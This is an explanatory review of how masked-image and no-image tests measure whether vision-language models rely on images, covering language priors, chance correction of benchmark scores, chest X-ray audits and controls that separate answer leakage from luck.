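# Masked-image tests of vision-language models and the choice of public images for them

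## What does it mean for a model to rely on an image?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it returns a word or a sentence. Such models read documents, describe scenes for people with poor sight and comment on medical scans. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with questions and reference answers. A correct answer on a benchmark may not be evidence that the model used the image, because the wording of a question often gives much of the answer away.

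A masked-image test usually measures visual reliance, the degree to which a model's answer depends on what the image shows. The tester removes, covers or degrades all or part of the image, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the answer changes. The altered version is called a masked input. The test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer can come from a model that didn't use the image or from one that could still read enough of the altered image to give the same answer. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed.

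### How the image reaches the language model

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) describes the standard design. Software first cuts the image into patches of fixed size. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns the patches into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. A projection layer converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The image tokens then join the question's tokens in one sequence, from which the language model generates an answer one token at a time.

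Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single image token, which a Qwen3 language model then processes. The language model had already been trained on text before any images were introduced. The engineers first trained only the merging network, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens, including text-only material to preserve the model's language ability.

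The finished system therefore contains a competent language model that receives the image tokens as extra context. Nothing in the architecture makes the answer depend on them. If they are deleted, the language model will continue the remaining text as it would any other prompt.

One might expect training to supply the missing pressure. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much pressure there is. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best possible model that uses the image reaches a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both question and image. The best possible model that ignores the image reaches H(A | Q). The gap between them is

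H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer for someone who already has the question. Where questions nearly settle their own answers, this is close to zero, and the loss hardly distinguishes the two models.

Ahmed and colleagues' second point is that ordinary training data pair every question with a proper image, so the loss does not constrain how the model behaves when the image is missing or wrong. They assume that the model then answers as if it had the image that the question makes most likely. The result about the loss concerns ideal models, so it shows what training permits but not how any particular model behaves. Their experiments favour the second point. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target, sharply reduced answers about absent evidence. Training on the exact contrast between right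 and wrong images that their theory recommends barely changed the problem.

The large number of image tokens may also reduce a model's reliance on the image. *When Language Overrules* (2025) proposes that many redundant image tokens dilute the attention each one receives, and its experiments removed up to 90% of them without loss of accuracy. Its evidence that models attend too little to the image on questions that need it comes from one model on one benchmark. Reliance also depends on the form of the answer. Ghosh and colleagues deleted all image tokens beyond a chosen layer of the language model. When that layer was early, one-token answers held up fairly well, but captions did not. A tester who asks for a single letter will probably find less reliance on the image than one who asks for a description of the same picture.

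### Language priors in the first datasets

A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that the question's wording makes likely, whatever the image shows. Researchers noticed it soon after the first large dataset for visual question answering, VQA, appeared in 2015 with some 204,000 images and 614,000 questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%.

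Part of the problem was that people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they asked about clock towers when the image showed one. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. By the formula above, the image can add at most about 0.14 bits of information about the answer to such a question, compared with one bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

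*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already tried a remedy on clipart, supplying two closely related scenes for nearly every yes/no question, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Photographs could not be edited that way, so Goyal and colleagues showed paid workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions, such as "What color is the banana?" The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of image and question. A model that receives only the question must answer wrongly for at least one of the two matched photographs, except in the roughly 9% of cases where new annotators gave the original answer for the second photograph too.

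Models trained on the old data did worse on the new, balanced data. Accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22% for MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, and from 48.21% to 41.40% for a question-only model. Another model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After retraining on balanced data, those figures were 49.4% and 17.7%, a small improvement.

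Balancing also left a loophole. The common answers in the training set were still the common answers in the test set, so learning them still paid. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, closed it with VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They re-sorted the questions so that no combination of question type and answer occurred on both sides of the split. In the version made from the first dataset, "tennis" is the most frequent sport in training and "skiing" in the test. The version made from VQA v2 gave these accuracies:

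| Model | Ordinary VQA v2 split (%) | VQA-CP v2 split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| SAN (uses attention over the image) | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

Here SAN and MCB received the whole image, and their scores still fell by 27 and 23 points. This shows that a prior can override a visible image, which a test that only removes the image cannot show.

Priors can help a model answer correctly. Most bananas are yellow, and a system that ignores this will do worse on ordinary photographs. Agrawal and colleagues built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from working out which answers are plausible. It beat SAN on VQA-CP v2, 31.30% to 24.96%, but lost to it on the ordinary split, 48.24% to 52.02%. The effect of priors is harder to test in current models, because their priors come largely from vast text collections that nobody can re-sort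 for a test.

### Three questions that a mask can ask

A model might be shown a photograph of a red bus, partly behind a tree, and asked "What colour is the bus?" A tester who masks this photograph could be trying to learn any of three things.

| What the tester wants to find out | What happens to the photograph | Desirable response |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reliance: does the answer depend on the image? | An edit turns the bus green, or the whole picture goes black | The answer changes with the evidence |
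| Abstention: does the model report that the evidence is missing? | The whole picture goes black | "I cannot tell from this image" |
| Occlusion robustness: can the model answer from what remains? | A patch covers half of the bus | "Red", as before |

If the model still answers "red" after masking, the answer is therefore a failure when the picture is entirely black, but a success when half the bus is still visible. The tester must determine whether the masked picture still contains the answer before scoring the response. Many disputes about masked-image results are disagreements about this step.

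In practice the evidence is often neither complete nor absent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, wrote 1,721 questions about 598 video clips and sorted them by what the clip shows: 661 that it settles, 429 where visible clues narrow the answer, and 631 where nothing visible bears on it. The right responses are an answer, a hedged guess and a refusal. On the 429 questions with partial clues, the model Qwen3-VL-8B reached the answer that the clues supported 79.2% of the time and hedged in none of those cases. When the prompt expressly offered all three kinds of response, it refused 51.3% of them. Someone who scored only the content of its first set of answers would call the model good at partial evidence, and someone who scored its caution would call it hopeless. Both would be right about what they measured. (These were natural gaps in video, not masks added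 to still images, but the same distinction applies.)

Occlusion benchmarks also raise the problem of when a model should answer and when it should abstain. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) introduces O-Bench, which tests how well models perceive partly hidden objects. Models are meant to answer despite the obstruction, but sometimes too much is hidden for a question to be answerable. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) included spatial questions that occlusion had made unanswerable, and tested whether models abstained on only those. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of unanswerable cases on which it abstained).

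### The kinds of mask

Testers mainly use six:

- No image: the model receives the question alone. This is the no-image test.
- Blank image: a picture of a single colour, usually black, takes the place of the original.
- Unrelated image: a genuine picture that the question is not about takes its place.
- Degraded whole image: noise, blur or partial blacking-out weakens the picture without regard to the question.
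- Region mask: a patch covers one chosen part, usually the part that the question is about.
- Dropped image tokens: the whole picture goes in, and the tester deletes some of its tokens after the encoder has produced them.

Blanking an image, removing it, dropping its tokens and masking a region of it are not interchangeable, because they act at different points in the pipeline. A blank image still passes through the encoder and gives the language model a full set of image tokens, whereas removing the image leaves none. Tokens are dropped after encoding, and *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the encoder may already have mixed information between patches by then, so deleting a token does not reliably delete what its patch showed. When a region is masked, the result can also depend on what fills it.

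Lan and colleagues ran several of these masks on the same models. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with the full image, 81% with three quarters of the image area black, and 50%, which is chance, with no image. The no-image result shows that the model depends on having a picture. The 81% has several possible explanations. The visible quarter may repeat what the rest showed, a rough impression of the scene may be enough for POPE, or the model may need only a little visual context to answer from a language prior.

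### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B each answer 75% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%. Without the images, A's accuracy falls to 25% and B's to 60%.

The simplest reading is that the images add 50 points to A's accuracy and 15 to B's. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of gap as the image's contribution. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides accuracy without the images by accuracy with them, which gives 0.33 for A and 0.80 for B. B's ratio is realistic, since the four leading models tested in *Mirage* kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The ratio has to be compared with chance, because A keeps a third of its score even though it does no better than chance without the images. By either measure, B's 75%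 is weak evidence that it can see, because it gets most of that score without the images.

B may still use the images when it has them, just as a person who could guess that a banana is yellow will still look at the banana. It may answer 60 questions in a hundred from the picture when there is one, and the same 60 from the wording when there is not, so we can't tell from the two totals whether B uses the images. We could tell by testing it on images that contradict the wording, which is why the near-twin images in VQA v2 are so useful.

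The totals also don't show that A is better than B at interpreting images. Out of 100 questions, B gets 40 wrong without the image. With the image, it gets at least 15 of those right, but it could get all 40 right if the image also causes it to miss 25 that it would otherwise have answered correctly. B's success rate with the image on the questions it fails without it is therefore between 37.5% and 100%. A fails 75 questions without the image, and the same calculation gives a range of 67% to 100%. The ranges overlap, and only a record of the answers to each question would narrow them.

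A's 25% is also ambiguous. It fits random guessing, but it also fits a model that refuses half the questions and gets half of the rest right. In that case, A would have a fair language prior but would not always answer from it. Models differ widely in how often they refuse. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the video and asked questions that the clips could not have answered anyway, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 42.6% of them and InternVideo2.5-8B refused 0.2%. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers will record a low score for a model that often refuses, and may mistake good abstention for a lack of prior knowledge.

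The instructions also affect accuracy. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was markedly lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. B's 60% therefore holds for a particular prompt, and the gap between A and B might be much smaller with a different one.

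## How much of a benchmark can be answered without the image?

To find out, a tester runs a model on the same benchmark twice, once with the images and once without. The no-image test has four steps:

1. Run the benchmark normally and record the model's accuracy.
2. Remove the image from every request, but keep the question, the answer options and the instructions word for word.
3. Run the model again with the same settings, and score its answers with the same key and the same rules.
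4. Compare the two accuracies with each other and with chance level.

Asadi and colleagues kept the wording so strictly that some of their prompts referred to a radiology image when there was none. Other parts of their instructions probably affected the scores. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt required the model to pick exactly one option. This discourages refusals, so even a model that is guessing should score about chance. The prompts also named the benchmark, which in a side experiment raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks tested.

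The researchers changed one setting between the two runs. OpenAI's model ran at high reasoning effort with the images but at medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes never finished. On the datasets they checked, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two settings.

### Scores on popular benchmarks

Chen, Li and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024 with MMStar, a benchmark that leaves out items models can solve without the image. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) cite MMStar in *MMGist* among the studies showing that many such items exist. In a larger check, they gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers per question from each model. Average accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, at 66.7%. It was 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge across many academic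 subjects.

A question counted as answerable from the text if average accuracy on it exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. By that standard, 40.7% of the questions could be answered without the image. Most of the five models were the smaller versions offered by their developers, so larger models might do better.

A text-only accuracy of 51.2% would be nearly all of the score of a model that gets 55% with the images, but only about 60% of the score of one that gets 85%. Asadi and colleagues therefore measured both accuracies for the same models. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, on six benchmarks. Three cover general subjects: MMMU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMMU, and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The others are VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions).

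Without images, these models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average across all six benchmarks. On single benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models answered 45–50% of MMMU-Pro correctly without the images, even though its makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. Unless the counts they report come from a separate run, this is wrong for two of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, both involving Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, the model answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

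### Image gain and the correction for chance

A model's accuracy is s with the images and b without them, and chance level is c. The image gain is s − b. Asadi and colleagues report the ratio b / s.

Suppose a model scores 75% with the images and 50% without them on four-option questions. The image gain is 25 points and the ratio is 67%. This ratio overstates how much of the model's performance came from the text, because both scores include the 25% that a model would get by guessing at random.

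A simple way to remove the luck is to assume that the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

In the example, the model knows 67% of the answers with the images and 33% without them. The corrected ratio is therefore 50%, not 67%. The factor 1 − c cancels when one k is divided by the other, which leaves

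corrected ratio = (b − c) / (s − c).

The size of the correction depends on how far the model's normal accuracy is above chance. A little algebra gives

1 − corrected ratio = (1 − raw ratio) × s / (s − c).

For a model that scores 75% with the images, the two ends of the 70–80% headline become:

| Answer format | Chance level (%) | A raw ratio of 70% becomes (%) | A raw ratio of 80% becomes (%) |
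|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | about 0 | 70 | 80 |
| Five options | 20 | 59 | 73 |
| Four options | 25 | 55 | 70 |
| Yes or no | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The raw ratio is not very informative for yes/no questions. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, which is 71% of the score of a model that gets 70% right with the images, and so falls within the headline range. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) make a similar point about single answers. When there are few possible answers, an answer may stay the same by chance after the image is removed. The chance is one half for a model that guesses at random on a yes/no question.

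This affects the headline result because one of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes/no questions in the version that Asadi and colleagues used. So small a sample also makes the corrected ratio imprecise. At an accuracy of around 70%, the sampling error is about four points either way. Chance accuracy is 50%, so only 20 of the 70 points are above chance, and an error of four points in b moves the corrected ratio by about 20 points.

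Chance cannot explain very high ratios. If a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images and its raw ratio is 99%, the corrected ratio is still above 96%. An unequal number of "yes" and "no" answers in the key might explain such a result.

Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the correction for three models on three of the other benchmarks. The table uses a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which they describe as having five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four.

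| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Image gain (points) | Raw ratio (%) | Corrected ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 75 | 64 |
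| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 55 | 35 |

The raw ratios average 63%, below the headline 70–80%, and the ratios corrected for chance average 47%. So the models kept a little under half of their above-chance performance on these benchmarks when the images were missing. That is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to measure vision.

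Of the three models, Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may rely more on the images than the others do. It may also have declined to answer more often when they were missing, despite the instruction to choose. In that case the correction would lower its score too much, because a model gains nothing by luck on questions it refuses to answer.

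### Yes/no questions about chest X-rays

The correction also assumes that a model with no information scores c, which can be wrong on yes/no questions. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% only if "yes" is correct half the time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

One study tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Most of the questions ask whether the X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia, and the rest ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. The better of these, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3%, which was higher than two of the five models that received the X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). The best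 of the five, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8%.

Dividing 55.3 by 68.8 gives a ratio of 80%, at the top of the headline range, although the two scores here come from different models. Correcting for a chance level of 50% lowers the ratio to 28%. Even that may be too high, since answering "no" to every question would have scored 52.0%.

The score also depends on how refusals are counted. For 251 of the questions about report sentences, MedGemma-27B-text returned a request for the image instead of an answer. Lotfinia and colleagues excluded unanswered questions when calculating the 55.3% score. Counting them as wrong would have lowered it to 49.8%.

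The audit's questions come from three sources, and MedGemma-27B-text's score varied widely between them. In one group of 452 questions, where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on the questions that both answered. It did so because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about a finding, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. In another group, the right answer was "yes" for 650 questions and "no" for 750, and the model scored 46.4%, worse than if it had always answered "no". It had no more information about the X-rays in one group than in the other, and its scores differed because "yes" was correct more often in the first.

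Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 49.4% by this measure on the questions about findings. A score near 50% was almost inevitable because the model received identical prompts for patients with and without the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues then compared it with Gemma-4-26B on the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, counting only those that both models answered. Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher, a real but small lead for a model that receives the X-ray. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

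Removing the X-rays from the vision-language models' input gave results that are hard to compare. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers. A tester who ran only the no-image test and counted refusals as wrong would conclude that Gemma-4-26B depended completely on the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues also swapped each X-ray for another patient's. When the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of the answers it had originally got right. It kept the other 46.4%, which were now wrong. When the correct answer was the same, it changed 22.3%. The gap of about 31 points shows that the model does use the image. A model that always gives the same answer would have a gap of zero, whatever the mix of "yes" and "no" in the answer key, so this measure needs no correction for chance.

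LLaVA-Med-7B had a gap of zero. It received every X-ray, and every answer it gave was "yes". Its accuracy on the questions about findings was 59.7%, which looks better than chance, but its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

### A text-only model trained on the benchmark

The tests so far measure how well existing models answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues also tried to measure how well a model could do this after being trained on the questions. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions cover whether a finding is present, where it is, and what diagnosis it suggests, among other things.

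Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, was trained further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with all the images removed. It was then tested on held-out questions, including a private ReXVQA test set. It outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

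The small model had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists presumably had not. It learned which answers tend to go with which ReXVQA questions, and this helped on the private test questions because they follow the same patterns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model has more medical skill than a radiologist. It is very strong evidence against the benchmark, though, because a top score that a model can get without seeing any X-rays is not evidence that a model can read them.

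It doesn't follow that the frontier models used the same patterns. They had not been through this training, and they may have earned their lower scores by looking at the X-rays. The result gives something closer to an upper limit, the score that the text makes possible for a model that has studied the question set. The ordinary no-image test gives the score that a particular model gets from the text as it stands. On the evidence from chest X-rays these can be far apart, since MedGemma-27B-text is nine times larger and has medical training, but barely beat a constant answer in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. (The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so practice may not be the whole explanation.)

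A model that depends on such patterns is also fragile, as the question-only model's sharp drop in accuracy on VQA-CP showed. The ReXVQA model's accuracy would probably drop similarly if the common answers changed, because the model has no other basis for its answers.

### Benchmarks that are hard without the image

Some benchmarks depend much more on the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) has 522 questions about photographs and video clips that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the photographs and clips and 6.6% without them. The image gain is 47 points, and the ratio of the second score to the first is 12%.

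Correcting for chance matters much less here. Models write their own answers, which must meet every criterion on a marking list to count as correct, so guessing usually gains little. The exceptions are questions with two possible answers, which account for most of the blind successes. Guo and colleagues ran each question three times. If the model could work out the answers to a fixed 6.6% of the questions from the text alone, it would have got about 34 right in all three runs. It did so for only 4, so most of the 6.6% looks like luck. They ran this check on only one model, but that model was the strongest of the 25 they tested, which makes the check fairly demanding.

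Singla and colleagues found similarly low scores with questions about 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. They used the original questions and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new ones for each image. For one of the four versions, it saw only the image, so the wording of the original question could not carry over. Six open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, scored between 1% and 10% without the images on every version. Adding the images raised their scores on the new questions by an average of 16 to 45 points.

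A low image gain in these results can mean that the questions were too hard for the model even with the image, rather than that it could answer them from the text. On the questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 10.0% with the images and 3.0% without them, a gain of 7 points. On the original questions, it scored 49.8% and 5.2%, a gain of 44.6 points. Its accuracy without the images was low on both sets, so the gain was smaller on the new questions because the model got most of them wrong even with the images. The gain alone does not show this, which is a good reason to publish both accuracies.

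The most puzzling result is that the six models got only 5–9% of the original questions right without the images. These questions come from existing benchmarks, including AI2D, on which the models that Yuan and colleagues tested got 66.7% from the text alone. Without the images, Singla and colleagues tested only small models, leaving out the commercial ones because of the cost, so their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the questions cannot be answered from the text. The 5–9% is also well below what random guessing would give on four-option questions, so the models must have answered many of the questions without a list of options or declined to answer them.

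Either explanation would make the image look more necessary than it does in a multiple-choice test of the same material. To test them, researchers could give one strong model the same questions without the images, once with the answer options and once without, and count its refusals separately.

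## Why do models answer correctly without the image, and can such questions be removed?

A correct answer without the image can come from at least five sources:

- Wording that gives the answer away. "Why is the man holding an umbrella in the rain?" has a likely answer before anyone sees the man. Yuan and colleagues call this answer leakage, and include questions to which only one of the options would be a sensible reply.
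- Weak wrong options. A Ukrainian examination for judges asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code can choose it without reading the question.
- World knowledge. "How tall is the refrigerator?" needs no picture, because most refrigerators are about the same height.
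- Regularities across a dataset. CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual skills, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. No single question reveals this, but a model that has seen many of them can learn it.
- Luck. Asked for the date of the vernal equinox, Qwen3-VL-2B gave each of the four options a probability between 20.8% and 28.3%, and the one it picked was right.

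The examination question comes from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), the refrigerator and book examples from *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and the equinox example from *Seeing is Believing* (2026). In any of these cases, contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can also help a model answer correctly without the image.

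### Controls that tell the sources apart

The no-image test captures all five sources of correct answers together. To separate them, testers withhold something other than the image, ask the question more than once, or train a text-only model.

| Control | What the model receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The answer options | The wrong options are weak |
| Question hidden | The image and the options | Only one option fits the picture |
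| Repeated sampling | The same text many times, often with the options reordered | The answers are not random guesses |
| Trained text-only model | Questions and options, after practice on the rest of the benchmark | The dataset has regularities that a model can learn |

Ovcharov ran the options-only control on 11,990 four-option questions from the judges' examination, which has no images. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw the options in eight random orders and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. The same control gave a chance-level score on LEXam, another set of law questions. LEXam's options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they contain nothing to recognise.

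A model that favors one answer position can seem to be exploiting a leak in the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by answering A to 92% of the questions, because A was the right answer slightly more often than B, C or D. Ovcharov corrects for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. The four accuracies of a model that chooses by position alone add up to 100%, so they average exactly 25%, and any excess must come from the content of the options. After this correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance, but 14 of the 18 models tested were within about three points of chance.

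Repetition helps to rule out luck. Haiku chose correctly in all eight orders for 1,419 questions, while independent random guessing would be expected to do so for about 0.2 questions (11,990 × 0.25⁸). But if a model consistently prefers an option for reasons unrelated to the truth, it will be right every time on a quarter of the questions. Repetition can't detect that kind of luck, but results from other models provide evidence against it. On a sample of the questions that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, eleven of twelve other models scored 52–79% from the options alone.

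*Seeing is Believing* uses a quicker check, which classes a correct answer as luck if the model gave every option a probability below 65%. This is a broad definition of luck, because a correct answer that the model gave a 60% probability, out of four options, is probably not luck alone.

Hiding the question reveals which items a model can answer from the image and options alone, a fault that the no-image test misses. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on PoVisLE, their benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language. They counted a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the options, which reduces the score expected from guessing to 0.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% with the full input, 24.0% without the image and 47.7% without the question. In many cases it apparently only had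 to find the option that matched the picture. For example, if a photograph shows a plate of dumplings and only one option is a food, a model can choose that option without seeing the question.

Kołos and colleagues used this control while building the benchmark and reviewed multiple-choice questions that models got right more than about 60% of the time with the question hidden. The six model configurations in the final test still scored 40–56% without seeing the question.

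Brown and colleagues use cross-validation to measure what a model could learn from the benchmark as a whole, which none of these controls does. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every part. The gain over the same model's score without this training estimates how much the benchmark's regularities raise the score. In the results below, each score is the average probability that the model gave to the right option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer was.

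| Benchmark | Before practice (%) | After practice (%) | Gain (points, from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor spaces) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before practice, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench and MMStar, so the two would have looked equally sound in an ordinary no-image test. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Practice didn't help on MMMU, yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the images mostly by using general knowledge. That seems right, although a stronger text-only model might find patterns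 that Qwen2-7B missed, and practice did raise plain accuracy on MMMU by 5.4 points.

Models can learn such regularities without training on the test itself, because their training data may come from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 VSI-Bench-style questions about other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

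### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this prompt than when they removed the image without comment, on all three benchmarks they tried with that model (MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro). Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, 23 had higher accuracy when the image was removed without comment, 5 had higher accuracy with the instruction to guess, and 2 showed no difference. If neither prompt were better, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times, so the drop is probably real.

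Their explanation is that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the information stated in the question. When it assumes there is an image, it describes an imagined one, and in doing so uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction changes how the model responds. The added text said that the image had been removed, invited a guess, and asked for a written reason. It also contradicted the earlier prompt, which still told the model to base its answer on the image. Any of these could lower accuracy by making the model hedge, decline to choose, or change a correct first answer. Refusals are plausible because the strongest open model in the chest X-ray audit declined every question about a finding when the X-ray was removed.

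Both prompts gave the same question, options and benchmark name, so the drop must come from how the model used them, which both explanations allow. The evidence for hidden patterns is weak on MMMU-Pro, because Qwen2-7B learned little from the original MMMU. Memorised test questions could still play a part. On the present evidence the simpler explanation is enough, and Asadi and colleagues call their own account of the mechanism inferential. A fairer experiment would vary the three parts of the instruction separately and distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

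Under either explanation, a designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the same model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. MicroVQA used guessing to find and remove language shortcuts, yet GPT-5.1 still scored well above chance on it without the images.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for different kinds of blind success in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. They start from the mirage, which Asadi and colleagues define as a confident description of an image that was never supplied. They suggest that mirages arise through two mechanisms, which also operate when an image is present. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms a false internal picture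 and answers from that.

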